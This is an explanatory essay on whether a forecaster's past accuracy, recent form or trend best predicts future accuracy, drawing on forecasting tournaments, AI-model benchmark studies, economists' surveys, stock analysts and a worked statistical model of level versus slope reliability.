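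Chang and colleagues take a more favourable view of practice, partly because average daily Brier scores fell over each season in both the trained and untrained groups. They conclude that the forecasters were getting better. But daily scores also fall as questions approach their deadlines, even if nobody learns anything. If most of the fall had come from learning, the veterans should have begun the next season well ahead of the newcomers and kept some of that lead. Perhaps they forgot between seasons what they had learned, but then their improvement would still be a poor guide to the following year.

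Their other evidence for practice is that people who made more forecasts per question were more accurate than people who made fewer in the same year. Revisiting questions may build skill, but each extra forecast is also a chance to use the latest news, which improves the score on that question even if the person learns nothing lasting.

An organiser could better predict who will improve if cognitive ability, motivation or practice made training more effective. Chang and colleagues tested for these effects. In the first year, people with higher ability gained less from scenario training, perhaps because they had less to learn. That pattern did not recur, and no other combination of training with these factors was significant. Mellers and colleagues had suggested a related test, reasoning that if practice helps weaker forecasters catch up, intelligence should matter less as the tournament goes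 on. In Chang and colleagues' models, the coefficient on cognitive ability barely changed, at 0.03 in the first year, 0.02 in the next two and 0.03 in the last. This is weak evidence against catching up, because by the fourth year nearly nine in ten of the forecasters in the analysis were new.

The largest improvement in the project also followed a change in circumstances. CXO Advisory, an investment research site, quotes Tetlock and Gardner as estimating that forecasters who qualified as superforecasters in the first year and joined an elite team became 50% more accurate in the second. The comparison of people just above and below the cut-off showed that the invitation itself caused a large gain, so a slope fitted across those two years would mostly measure the effect of joining the team. Forecasters join the team for the first time only once, so there is no reason to expect another jump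 of that size.

For human forecasters, the best-documented causes of improvement act only once, which is a good reason to give less weight to scores from before the change. If Daniel took a course or joined a strong team after his bad first year, that year is weak evidence of his current accuracy. The average of his last two years, +0.35, is then a fairer summary than +0.1, though it is still below Ruth's +0.5.

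### One AI model on questions from different years

AI systems offer a clearer case of forecasting skill that keeps rising, but only if we distinguish a single model from a developer's successive models. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after release, so it does not become more skilled by answering questions, but the developer's next model may be much better. The first model's record and the developer's record can therefore improve at quite different rates.

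In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum compare prediction rules on individual models. They gave 19 openly available models questions from 12 collections of dated material, including medical abstracts, patents, court cases and news, and grouped each model's answers by the date of the material. Each series of yearly scores therefore shows how one unchanging model handles texts from 2015, 2016 and so on, not how rapidly successive AI systems have improved.

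Scores can still change without any change in ability, because the material changes. The researchers tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 separately, and both did better on questions about more recent news but worse at matching more recent scientific papers with the work they cite. Similarly, a human forecaster who knows a lot about elections and little about trade will appear to get worse if the tournament turns to tariffs.

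The researchers predicted the next score in each series from the scores up to that point. Their prediction rules closely match level, recent form and trend, so this is the closest substitute for the missing test on human forecasters. The errors below are in points on a 100-point scale.

| Prediction rule | What it uses | Average error, yearly | Average error, monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical mean | Level | 3.08 | 2.16 |
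| Latest score | Recent form (last period only) | 2.00 | 1.74 |
| Exponential smoothing | Recent form (weights fade with age) | 2.09 | 1.37 |
| Linear extrapolation | Trend | 2.76 | 1.53 |
| Damped Holt | Recent form plus a fading slope | 2.36 | 1.39 |
| Chronos-2 | Patterns from a pretrained time-series model | 1.94 | 1.34 |

Level did worst in both columns, so older scores had lost some of their value. But the rules that extended a slope did not do best. On yearly data, linear extrapolation had errors 38% larger than repeating the latest score. On monthly data, it did better than repeating the latest score but worse than exponential smoothing, which averages past scores and gives recent ones more weight. The damped Holt method adds a slope to exponential smoothing, which made it slightly worse on monthly data and clearly worse on yearly data. Chronos-2, a general model for predicting time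 series, did best on both, though on yearly data it was barely better than repeating the latest score.

The difference between the columns probably comes from noise. A month contains fewer questions than a year, so a single monthly score is less reliable and averaging several helps. The latest yearly score is already a good estimate on its own.

Another test of the rules used the scores of 28 models on LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,055 programming problems published between May 2023 and April 2025. Repeating the latest monthly score cut the error by 45% compared with using the historical mean. Linear extrapolation did almost exactly as well, and exponential smoothing did slightly worse. So extrapolating a trend does not always increase the error, but even here it gave no advantage over repeating the latest score.

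An organiser choosing among candidates needs to predict which will do best, so an error that affects every candidate equally doesn't change the choice. The researchers separated these shared errors from the rest, much as relative accuracy removes the difficulty of a question. Without them, the latest score's advantage over the historical mean fell from 35% to 26% on yearly data and from 20% to 3% on monthly data. Choosing models by their latest monthly score gave worse results than choosing by their long-run average. Chronos-2 kept an advantage of 23% on both yearly and monthly data. A noisy latest score can therefore predict the general level of next month's results well but rank the candidates badly.

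Average past accuracy can be a bad guide when one candidate has overtaken another. In a test of sorting research papers by subject from their titles, choosing the model with the best historical mean would have meant picking a version of Meta's Llama in all 11 years examined, but a version of Alibaba's Qwen was the best model in 10 of them. Llama had done better on the oldest papers, and those scores kept its average ahead long after Qwen had overtaken it. An organiser fears making the same mistake when passing over Daniel. Comparing recent scores is enough to avoid it, because they show when one candidate has overtaken the other.

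The tasks in this study are ordinary benchmarks, and most don't involve predicting future events, so the error reductions can't be applied directly to people who forecast elections or AI milestones. The study does show that a record can become out of date even when the rate of past improvement isn't the best predictor of later performance.

### Successive AI forecasting systems

Successive AI systems have improved at actual forecasting, and someone who relied on past accuracy would have underestimated the later ones. Robert de Neufville writes in his newsletter, Telling the Future (2026), that a year earlier he had said the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He still thinks that was probably true at the time, but he now considers the two close.

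He cites three results. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably caught up with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its benchmark for comparing the two. An agent from the company Preseen finished third in the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament. In the Summer Cup, which was still running when he wrote, AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first.

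De Neufville works with Preseen, so he has a stake in the subject, but he compares the tournament results to exhibition matches and does not treat them as proof that AI agents equal human forecasters. Parity on ForecastBench means that the researchers could not statistically distinguish the two groups, so there may still be a small difference in either direction. The number of AI agents near the top of a table also depends on how many entered, and the rankings in an unfinished tournament can change a good deal as the last questions resolve.

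An earlier projection gives a rough test of how well the trend predicted these results. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) launched FutureEval, which tracks AI models' accuracy on its questions against that of human forecasters. Humans were still more accurate at the time, but Metaculus projected that AI systems could pass its community of forecasters by April 2026 and its selected professionals, the Pro Forecasters, by mid-2027.

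The projection was right about the direction, and a prediction that humans would keep their February lead now looks much worse. It is harder to tell whether the projection was right about April. FutureEval's leaderboard tests each model with a standard prompt, whereas the agents in the Metaculus Cup are forecasting systems that developers have built with their own research tools. The agents also compete with individual people. A community forecast combines many people's estimates and is usually harder to beat, so an agent could win the cup without being more accurate than the community.

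Metaculus's projected date for parity with the professionals has not arrived. Parity on ForecastBench came about a year before that date, which may mean that Metaculus was too cautious, but ForecastBench uses different questions and people. Extending the trend seems to have been much better than assuming no change, though the available results don't establish how accurate the projected dates were.

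The trend worked better here because its causes continued. Developers kept training new models with more computing power, which gave people building forecasting agents better models to use. A course or a new team changes a person's forecasting once, but a developer can replace the whole system every few months. The trend therefore predicts the accuracy of the developer's next system, not of any model already in use. If Preseen put a new model into its agent, the agent's third place in the spring would partly reflect the old model. That record might underestimate the new agent, but the difference could only be measured on new questions.

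Stronger AI agents also change the pool that people are scored against, so a tournament with many of them can make human forecasters seem to be getting worse when they are not. To compare Ruth with Daniel, an organiser should score both against only the other people in the tournament.

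## The view that persistence depends on conditions

A forecaster's rivals can change from one season to the next, and so can conditions in the wider world. An economist who did well through ten quiet years may do badly in a banking crisis, while a colleague with a mediocre record from those years does well. On this view, a record predicts later accuracy only if later conditions resemble the ones in which the forecaster made it. An organiser who accepts this would want to know what was happening in the world in each of Daniel's three years before interpreting his scores.

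The Good Judgment tournament lasted four years, which is too short to test well whether persistence depends on conditions. Economists and stock analysts have made regular forecasts for decades, through both recessions and calm periods. Most of these forecasts are single numbers, such as next year's growth rate, so researchers usually score them by the size of the error instead of the Brier score.

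### Economists in calm and volatile periods

The best evidence for the view comes from the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has collected economists' forecasts of euro-area growth, inflation and unemployment every quarter since 1999. Rich and Tracy (2024), in *All Forecasters Are Not the Same*, analysed the surveys up to 2018. They included only people who had made at least 50 forecasts of a given kind, which left 21 to 34 forecasters, depending on the variable and the forecast horizon.

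Rich and Tracy measure how difficult a quarter was by the panel's average error. They then fit a straight line for each person:

forecaster's error = fixed part + sensitivity × panel's average error

A typical forecaster has a fixed part of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. Someone with a negative fixed part and a sensitivity above 1 makes small errors in calm quarters, but those errors grow faster than other people's as forecasting gets harder. Someone with a positive fixed part and a sensitivity below 1 shows the opposite pattern. To beat the panel in all conditions, a forecaster needs a negative fixed part and a sensitivity below 1.

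Few of the economists were always better or always worse than the panel, whatever the conditions. Most fell into two groups of about equal size, one relatively accurate in calm periods and the other in volatile ones. The table shows the ranks that the fitted lines predict for six of the 33 people who forecast growth one year ahead. Each column is a level of difficulty, measured by the panel's average error in percentage points.

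| Forecaster | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 6.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 22 | 4th | 1st | 1st | 1st | 6th |
| No. 23 | 10th | 9th | 4th | 7th | 7th |
| No. 37 | 1st | 4th | 8th | 14th | 25th |
| No. 52 | 30th | 28th | 15th | 8th | 4th |
| No. 94 | 29th | 22nd | 7th | 2nd | 1st |
| No. 36 | 32nd | 33rd | 33rd | 33rd | 30th |

Forecaster 37 falls from first to 25th as conditions worsen, and forecaster 94 rises from 29th to first. Only three of the 33 forecasters (22, 23 and 88) stay in the top third at all eight levels of difficulty that Rich and Tracy report, and three others stay in the bottom third.

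The final column exaggerates how much this matters in practice, because the panel's average error exceeded 1.45 points in only about one quarter in ten. Between an average error of 0.50 and one of 1.50, which covers most ordinary variation, the 33 predicted ranks correlate at 0.65. Between the two most extreme levels, the correlation is −0.17. So a ranking from moderately calm quarters is still a fair guide to fairly difficult ones, but it is useless in a crisis. (Both correlations compare points on fitted lines, so they leave out the luck that would lower a correlation between actual results.)

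A high rank in a crisis may also reflect constant pessimism rather than skill at forecasting crises. The largest growth errors came around the global financial crisis, when output fell much further than most people expected, so an economist who was always pessimistic would have done well in those quarters and badly in most others. Rich and Tracy suggest that the camps might reflect different models or different views of which errors are costly, but they do not test these explanations. They did check whether the more accurate forecasters had better private information. If so, those who strayed furthest from the consensus should have been more accurate, but on average they were less accurate.

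Chance also produces some of the two-camp pattern. When luck makes a fitted line too steep, it usually makes the fixed part too low as well, so even identical forecasters would appear to split into people who are good in calm periods and people who are good in volatile ones. Rich and Tracy's tests take this into account. The tests cover three variables, two horizons and two types of forecast (a single number and a set of probabilities), for a total of 12 cases. They reject the hypothesis that everyone had the same sensitivity in every case except the single-number forecast of inflation one year ahead. The camps are therefore probably real, but the table may overstate how far individuals move.

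Rich and Tracy also argue that people tend to stay in the same category when they forecast other variables. For forecasts given as probabilities, 19 of the 23 people who took part in all six combinations of variable and horizon had more than half of their simulated estimates in a single category. That threshold is easy to pass because most estimates fall into two categories. Someone assigned to one of the two by coin toss for each combination would, on average, be in their more frequent category for about 66% of the combinations.

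Their correlations between average errors are more informative. For single-number forecasts, a person's average error relative to the panel on one variable and horizon typically correlated at 0.2 to 0.4 with the same measure on another. For probability forecasts, the correlation was 0.7 to 0.8. This suggests that average accuracy carries over from one economic variable to another, at least for probability forecasts, the kind that tournaments use. That fits poorly with Rich and Tracy's conclusion that the differences do not come from innate ability. Some of the correlation may reflect a person's habit of spreading probabilities widely or narrowly, which would affect their scores on every variable.

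### When a change of conditions looks like a trend

Suppose Daniel forecasts growth, and his expected error is always 0.4 points plus 0.6 times the panel's average error. Nothing about him changes over three years, but forecasting gets harder each year.

| | Panel's average error | Daniel's error | Daniel's lead over the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Year 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
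| Year 3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | +0.2 |

His record slopes upward by 0.2 points a year, though neither learning nor luck contributed. Extending the slope predicts a lead of 0.4 in year four, which will be right only if the panel's average error rises again, to 2.0. If year four is as hard as year three, his latest result will be the best predictor. If conditions return to those of year two, his plain average of zero will be right. If they return to those of year one, he will fall behind the panel again, and all three predictions will be too high.

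Using relative accuracy doesn't remove this problem, because Daniel gains on the panel just by being less affected by the difficulty. An organiser could check for real improvement by comparing his results in periods of similar difficulty. If he trailed by 0.2 points in one calm year and led by 0.1 in a later calm year, a change in conditions wouldn't explain the gain.

Improvement can also be mistaken for sensitivity to conditions. Rich and Tracy's lines assume that each person's fixed part and sensitivity stayed the same for up to 20 years. An economist who became more skilled between the calm mid-2000s and the financial crisis would therefore appear to be good in volatile periods. Adding each forecaster's own time trend to the equation would help separate the two explanations, and the survey has enough quarters to do this for its regular participants. Rich and Tracy's model has no such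 term, so it can't show how many of the apparent camp members were really improving or getting worse.

Knowing who does well in which conditions would be useful if organisers could also predict the conditions. In an appendix, Rich and Tracy reweight eight surveys, giving more weight to people whose fitted lines put them ahead of the panel at that survey's level of difficulty. The weighted average of individual errors was between 13% and 36% lower than the simple average, with a median reduction of 24%. But the calculation uses lines fitted to the same data, and it uses the actual difficulty, which nobody knows until the outcomes arrive. It also averages individual errors rather than measuring the error of a combined forecast, so the gain from weighting a real panel could be quite different.

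### Whether the differences between economists exceed chance

The argument about conditions assumes that economists have lasting differences in skill. Someone in any group will have the best record even if everyone is equally skilled, so testing this assumption requires checking whether the gap between the best and worst records is wider than luck would produce.

D'Agostino, McQuinn and Whelan (2010), in *Are Some Forecasters Really Better Than Others?*, devised a test and applied it to the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which began in 1968. Their data cover 309 people, who made an average of 20 forecasts each. They divided each person's squared error by the average squared error for that quarter, then averaged the results over the person's record. A score of 1 is typical, and a lower score is better.

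Next, they randomly reassigned each quarter's forecasts among the people who had taken part in that quarter. Doing this for every quarter gives an imaginary history in which nobody has lasting skill, but everyone joins and leaves the survey when they really did. They created 1,000 such histories and recorded the range of scores at each place in the ranking. A real score outside the middle 90% of that range is evidence that forecasters differ.

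The table gives their results for current-quarter output. The first two score columns cover people with at least ten forecasts, and the last two leave out the worst fifth of that group.

| Place in the ranking | Actual score | Range from chance | Actual, without worst fifth | Range from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.32 | 0.26–0.48 | 0.41 | 0.32–0.56 |
| Top 5% | 0.50 | 0.53–0.63 | 0.59 | 0.59–0.69 |
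| Top 25% | 0.66 | 0.76–0.82 | 0.73 | 0.81–0.86 |
| Median | 0.83 | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94 | 0.95–1.00 |
| Worst | 6.74 | 1.96–3.36 | 2.17 | 1.64–2.54 |

The clearest result concerns the worst forecasters. The imaginary histories contain the same huge errors as the real one, so a worst score of 6.74 means that huge errors tended to come from the same people. D'Agostino and colleagues suggest that these people may not have taken the survey very seriously. After removing the worst fifth, they found very limited evidence of differences among the rest and concluded that most participants had roughly equal ability.

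The top row gives reason for caution about picking panel members from the head of a ranking. Even if forecasters did not differ in skill, the best record would show squared errors of only about a quarter to a half of the average. The real winner's 0.32 is well within that range.

But the conclusion of roughly equal ability is a little stronger than the figures support. Even with the worst fifth of forecasters excluded, the score a quarter of the way down the ranking was better than chance would produce for both output and inflation, in the current quarter and a year ahead. This suggests modest differences among ordinary forecasters, though the test can't confirm that the top forecaster is exceptional.

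Meyler's *Forecast performance in the ECB SPF* (2020) adapted the same test to 20 years of data from the European survey. He found no forecaster who was consistently and significantly better or worse than the others, according to Central Banking's *ECB paper looks at professional inflation forecasters*. Rich and Tracy reached the opposite conclusion from the same survey, and there are two plausible reasons for the disagreement.

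Year-ahead forecasts made every quarter overlap. A forecaster who happens to be right about the next four quarters will probably look good again three months later, because three of those quarters are the same. Randomly reassigning forecasts among forecasters breaks up these runs of luck, so it makes the range of results expected from chance too narrow. To avoid this, Meyler compared only surveys four quarters apart. As Rich and Tracy point out, that leaves much less data for detecting real differences.

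The other reason is that dividing by the quarter's average error assumes that everyone's errors grow in proportion as forecasting gets harder. If one economist is good in calm periods and another in volatile ones, their average errors over a long and varied period may be almost the same. A test that compares averages will then find little difference between them, even though they differ in ways that matter for the next quarter.

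Rich and Tracy also applied a newer test by Hounyo and Lahiri (2023), which allows for overlapping forecasts and for shocks that affect everyone. It rejected equal ability at every place in the ranking, but this result is hard to interpret. For growth one year ahead, the median forecaster scored 0.995, against a simulated range of 1.76 to 2.59. Even the worst forecaster, at 1.547, scored better than the simulated range of 2.71 to 4.21. The simulated scores are roughly twice the real ones throughout the ranking, and the relative gap between best and worst is much the same in both. The rejection therefore seems to reflect the overall size of the simulated scores more than an unusually wide spread of ability. Rich and Tracy's own tests are better evidence that the forecasters differ in ability.

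The type of forecast matters too. Clements (2020), in *Are Some Forecasters' Probability Assessments of Macro Variables Better Than Those of Others?*, applied the random-reassignment test to the probabilities that participants in the US survey gave for different ranges of growth and inflation, and concluded that some participants were better than others. For output growth, the differences were clear one quarter ahead but hard to detect four quarters ahead. At the shorter horizon, the score 25% of the way down the ranking was 0.39, while chance would give 0.52 to 0.71. At the longer horizon, it was 0.80, within the 0.78 to 0.88 that chance would give.

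The one-quarter gap remained when Clements left out forecasts by inexperienced participants, with a score of 0.32 against 0.54 to 0.74 from chance. Clements had considered whether newcomers could explain the result, since they may find probability forecasts harder than single numbers. If they did, the apparent differences in skill would partly be differences in experience, and newcomers might catch up.

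### Past accuracy among stock analysts

Stock analysts, who forecast company earnings, provide much larger samples than surveys of economists. Chan, Ikenberry and colleagues (2004), in *Are all analysts equal?*, followed US analysts from 1984 to 2002, with about 2,500 in an average year. For each company, they took every analyst's latest forecast six months before the end of the financial year and ranked the forecasts from 0 (least accurate) to 1 (most accurate). They then averaged each analyst's ranks across companies.

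These averages correlated at only 0.079 from one year to the next. Using the past three years instead of one raised the correlation to 0.09. Among analysts present in both periods, 29% stayed in the same quarter of the ranking, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The most accurate quarter had past errors of 12.7 cents a share and the least accurate had 20.1 cents, but the following year their errors were nearly equal, at 14.5 and 14.9 cents.

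Persistence was far higher in forecasting tournaments than among analysts, partly because tournament records were longer. On a single company, analysts' scores in adjacent years correlated at 0.038, about the same as the correlation between a participant's scores on two questions in the tournament study by Mellers and colleagues. But the median analyst covered about seven companies, while the average participant tried more than 100 questions.

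Record length is only part of the explanation. If luck were independent across companies, averaging seven scores should have raised the correlation between years to about 0.2, more than twice what Chan and colleagues found. Analysts usually cover companies in the same industry, so a wrong guess about, say, oil prices could spoil several forecasts at once. Seven forecasts that depend on the same guess contain much less information about skill than seven unrelated ones.

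An analyst's employer also matters. Chan and colleagues found that, other things being equal, forecasts from large brokerage firms ranked about 0.02 higher on the 0-to-1 scale. Persistence was also stronger for firms' average scores than for individual analysts' scores. Of the firms in the top quarter, 28% stayed there the next year and 17% fell to the bottom quarter, compared with 21% and 16% of the individual analysts in the top quarter. Larger firms may have more research staff and easier access to company managers, which an analyst would lose by changing jobs.

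Past accuracy may nevertheless be as good a guide as anything else about an analyst. Brown (2001), in *How Important Is Past Analyst Forecast Accuracy?*, compared a model that uses past accuracy with one that uses five analyst characteristics. The two were equally good at separating more accurate analysts from less accurate ones, for both annual and quarterly forecasts. Past accuracy is therefore an efficient summary, but the five characteristics are weak predictors, so matching them doesn't mean it predicts well. In the regressions by Chan and colleagues, three years of past accuracy explained well under 1% of the variation in next year's scores for individual companies. Adding the age of the forecast in days raised this to 1.7%.

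Forecasts of 26 US macroeconomic statistics from August 1998 to March 2007 give more support to the use of long records. Accuracy persisted in these forecasts too, and how much it persisted depended on the analyst's long-term past accuracy and overall ability across all the statistics. Both measure the analyst's level of accuracy, the first pooled over time and the second across statistics.

One regression by Chan and colleagues comes close to testing improvement. It predicts an analyst's next score from their three-year average and whether they finished in the top tenth in the latest year. The average appears to include that year. If so, when two analysts have the same average but only one finished in the top tenth, that analyst's earlier years must have been worse. The regression therefore roughly compares a rising record with a flatter one, like Daniel's and Ruth's if their averages were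 equal.

The analysts who had just reached the top tenth scored about 0.015 lower the next year, after allowing for other characteristics. If recent improvement predicted later accuracy, they would have scored higher. Chan and colleagues suggest that an exceptional year partly reflects temporary luck, which would make a steady record slightly more reliable than a recent jump. The effect is small, though, and the indicator identifies only a single very good year, so it can't show whether analysts who rise gradually from the bottom to the middle keep improving.

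### How investors read an analyst's record

Share prices reflect how far investors trust an analyst's record. Chen, Francis and Jiang (2004), in *Investor learning about analyst predictive ability*, studied 73,187 quarterly earnings forecasts made between 1990 and mid-2000 by analysts whose records began when they were new. They measured how far a company's share price moved when an analyst issued a forecast that differed from the consensus.

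In their model, investors begin with a general expectation about new analysts and gradually replace it with the analyst's own average error. After *N* forecasts with known results, the weight on the analyst's own record is:

weight = 0.1*N* ÷ (1 + 0.1*N*)

The researchers estimated the 0.1 from the size of the price movements. With that value, the weight is 9% after one result, 50% after ten and 77% after 34.

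One of their examples shows why the length of a track record matters. Investors expect an average error of 0.10 from any new analyst. Analyst A's error has averaged 0.01 over 500 forecasts, B's 0.01 over two, and C's 0.04 over 100. With the estimated weights, investors should expect errors of about 0.01 from A, 0.085 from B and 0.045 from C. They should therefore trust C more than B, even though B's average error is lower.

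Share prices fitted this pattern, as investors responded more strongly to analysts with accurate records when those records were long. Once Chen and colleagues included accuracy multiplied by the weight for record length, accuracy alone had no detectable further effect. The whole model explained only about 0.4% of the variation in price movements over two days, since many other things move share prices.

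These results concern what investors believe about analysts' records. The researchers measured investors' reaction to each forecast but did not test whether the analysts whom investors trusted more were later more accurate. Investors could apply a sensible rule for long and short records and still overestimate how much analysts differ. This is a real possibility because Chan and colleagues found weak persistence over much of the same period.

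Chen and colleagues also tried giving recent errors more weight, in case analysts' ability changed over time. This made little difference because the weighted and unweighted averages correlated at 0.95. It was therefore hard to tell from share prices whether investors were using analysts' overall accuracy or their recent accuracy. The correlation is high partly because the study used raw errors, scaled only by share price. An analyst who follows a company with erratic earnings will have large errors under either weighting, even if the analyst's skill has changed.

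## Why a trend is harder to estimate than a level

An organiser can easily calculate the average and slope of a forecaster's record, but will find it much harder to judge how much of each is luck. Luck reduces the accuracy of predictions based on the slope far more than that of predictions based on the average, and a short derivation shows why.

### A model of one forecaster's record

Suppose that a forecaster's relative accuracy in any season is

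relative accuracy = level + slope × centred time + luck

Centred time counts seasons from the middle of the record. Over four seasons it takes the values −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Level is then the forecaster's true accuracy at the midpoint, and slope is the true change per season. Luck averages zero, has the same variance *s*² every season, and is independent from one season to the next.

If we counted time from the first season instead, "level" would mean accuracy at the start. An unlucky first season would make the estimated start too low and the estimated slope too steep. With four seasons, the errors in these two estimates would have a correlation of −0.80, so a pool of people who never changed would seem to contain many poor starters who improved. Counting from the midpoint makes the errors uncorrelated.

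The best estimate of level is the plain average of the *T* seasons. Averaging divides the variance of luck by the number of seasons:

error variance of the level = *s*² ÷ *T*

To estimate the slope, we multiply each season's score by its centred time, add up the products and divide by the sum of the squared centred times. The error variance is therefore *s*² divided by that same sum, which equals *T*(*T*² − 1) ÷ 12:

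error variance of the slope = 12*s*² ÷ (*T*(*T*² − 1))

Reliability compares this error with the real differences between people. Brandmaier, von Oertzen and colleagues (2018), in *Precision, Reliability, and Effect Size of Slope Variance*, give the standard formula:

slope reliability = variance of true slopes ÷ (variance of true slopes + error variance of the slope)

They warn that this index can mislead researchers about a study's chance of detecting differences in slope, because it leaves out how much people differ in level. When time is centred, this index and the one they propose in its place give the same answer.

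In a constructed example, forecasters have four-season records. Luck has a variance of 1 each season, and the forecasters' true levels also have a variance of 1. Their true slopes are unrelated to their levels and have a variance of 0.01, or a standard deviation of 0.1 per season. Scores in adjacent seasons then correlate at about 0.5, between the 0.36 for the 2018 volunteers and the 0.70 for the more active Good Judgment forecasters.

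The slope estimate is more precise than the level estimate, with an error variance of 0.20 compared with 0.25. But the variance of true levels is a hundred times that of true slopes, so reliability is 0.80 for the level and about 0.05 for the slope, which means about 95% of the variation in measured slopes is luck. Vidal-Piñeiro, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem in brain research. In *Reliability of structural brain change in cognitively healthy adult samples*, they explain that estimates of change are often less reliable than estimates of level because people differ much less in how they change.

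### Predicting the next season

The next season is 2.5 seasons after the midpoint of the record. Extending the slope that far multiplies its error by 2.5, and so its error variance by 6.25. Adding the error variance of the level gives a total of 0.25 + 6.25 × 0.20 = 1.5.

Using the plain average as the prediction avoids that error but ignores any true slope. Its error variance is 0.25 + 6.25 × 0.01 = 0.31, about a fifth as large. (Both figures measure how far the prediction falls from the forecaster's true accuracy next season. Luck in that season adds 1 to each.)

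Extrapolation beats the average only if the true slopes vary more than the errors in the estimated slopes, because the factor of 6.25 applies to both. This means slope reliability must exceed 0.5. The threshold is the same for a record of any length, but a longer record makes it easier to reach. In the table, only the number of seasons differs from the example.

| Seasons | Reliability of the average | Reliability of the slope | Error variance, plain average | Error variance, extrapolated trend |
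|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 2.33 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

Extrapolation becomes more accurate than the plain average at 11 seasons, partly because older results have made the average less accurate. Averaging only the last six seasons would still be more accurate than either, with an error variance of 0.29. The calculation also assumes that each forecaster's slope stays constant for 12 seasons, which seems unlikely.

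Dividing a short record into smaller pieces barely improves the estimate of the slope. If an organiser scores the same four seasons month by month, each score covers fewer questions and contains more luck, so the slope's error variance only falls from 0.20 to about 0.19. Doubling the number of questions in each season would reduce the variance from 0.20 to 0.10, while doubling the number of seasons would reduce it to 0.024, because the extra seasons add data and also lie further from the midpoint.

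Vidal-Piñeiro and colleagues found that longer follow-up also helped in brain-scan studies. Two-year studies needed about 2.7 times as many participants as four-year studies to reach the same statistical power, and four times as many as six-year studies. Adding scans within the same period made comparatively little difference.

Slopes can still be measured. *Optimal two-time point longitudinal models for estimating individual-level change* argues that even two measurements can capture individual change very well if the instrument is reliable and enough time passes between them. In the four-season example, comparing only the first and last seasons gives an error variance of 0.22, slightly worse than using all four. But a season of forecasts is a much noisier measurement than a brain scan, and few forecasters have records long enough to make up for the noise.

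### A steady forecaster and an improving one

Forecasters A and B are four-season versions of Ruth and Daniel. A scores 0.5 every season, and B scores −0.3, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. B's scores average 0.3 and rise by 0.4 per season, so extending the trend to the fifth season gives 0.3 + 2.5 × 0.4 = 1.3 for B, and the same method gives 0.5 for A.

Extrapolation weights the four seasons' scores by −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, so B's bad first season raises the prediction. If B had scored −1.3 that season rather than −0.3, the prediction would be 1.8 instead of 1.3.

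A better method is shrinkage, which pulls each estimate toward the group average in proportion to its unreliability. Here the group average is zero for both level and slope, so we multiply A's and B's levels by 0.80 and their slopes by 0.048:

A: 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.40

B: 0.80 × 0.3 + 2.5 × 0.048 × 0.4 = 0.29

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Extrapolated trend | 0.50 | 1.30 |
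| Prediction after shrinkage | 0.40 | 0.29 |

Shrinkage ranks the forecasters in the opposite order from extrapolation. B's regular rise is no better evidence than an uneven one with the same average and slope, though its regularity makes it look convincing. If nobody's skill changed, luck alone would still give about 19 in 100 forecasters a slope at least as steep as B's.

The choice is still close, with A having about a 56% chance of being the better forecaster next season if skill and luck follow bell curves. The slope hardly helps with the decision, since shrinking the level and ignoring the slope gives an error variance of 0.263, and adding the slope with its ideal weight lowers that only to 0.260.

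After shrinkage, the prediction for B gives the four seasons weights of about 0.16, 0.19, 0.21 and 0.24. When slopes are this unreliable, an organiser who makes the best possible use of the trend gives recent seasons slightly more weight and never counts a bad start in a forecaster's favour.

### When recent form predicts best

In the model, each forecaster improves or declines at a steady rate, but actual skill may drift without direction. A forecaster might do better one year from covering a familiar region, slip somewhat the next year after taking a demanding job, and then recover. If so, past changes help to show how good the forecaster is now, but not whether the next change will be up or down.

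Suppose that true skill changes by a random amount each season, independently of its earlier changes. Luck still has a variance of 1, and the organiser again has four seasons of results. The table shows the error variance of predictions from a plain average, the latest score, an extrapolated trend and a recent-form rule, which weights the seasons 1, 2, 3 and 4 from earliest to latest.

| Standard deviation of the change in skill per season | Plain average | Recent form | Latest score | Extrapolated trend |
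|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 1.04 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 1.25 | 1.88 |
| 1.0 | 2.13 | 1.76 | 2.00 | 3.00 |

Recent form predicts better than the plain average once skill typically changes by more than about 0.35 per season. Extrapolation is the worst rule in every row because it treats luck and random changes in skill as a trend.

Recent form can predict better than either the plain average or extrapolation, even when forecasters have steady slopes. With the same weights, it beats the plain average when the standard deviation of true slopes is above about 0.15 per season, and it beats extrapolation until that standard deviation reaches about 0.55. It captures part of a true rise while adding much less noise than extrapolation does. Similarly, exponential smoothing beat linear extrapolation in the monthly data of the benchmark study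 described earlier.

Under this rule, A and B both score exactly 0.5, so an organiser who thinks skill drifts a lot has no reason to prefer either.

### How much forecasters' true slopes vary

The ranking of A and B after shrinkage depends on the assumed spread of true slopes. B ranks above A if the standard deviation of true slopes is above about 0.2 per season, twice the value in the example. The threshold is lower when luck affects the scores less, and is about 0.14 if adjacent seasons correlate at 0.70.

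In the first two years of the Good Judgment tournament, forecasters' true levels of relative accuracy had a standard deviation of roughly 0.27. A threshold of 0.2 in the example therefore corresponds to a typical gain or loss of about 0.05 per season. That is about half the benefit of the tournament's training course, repeated every season.

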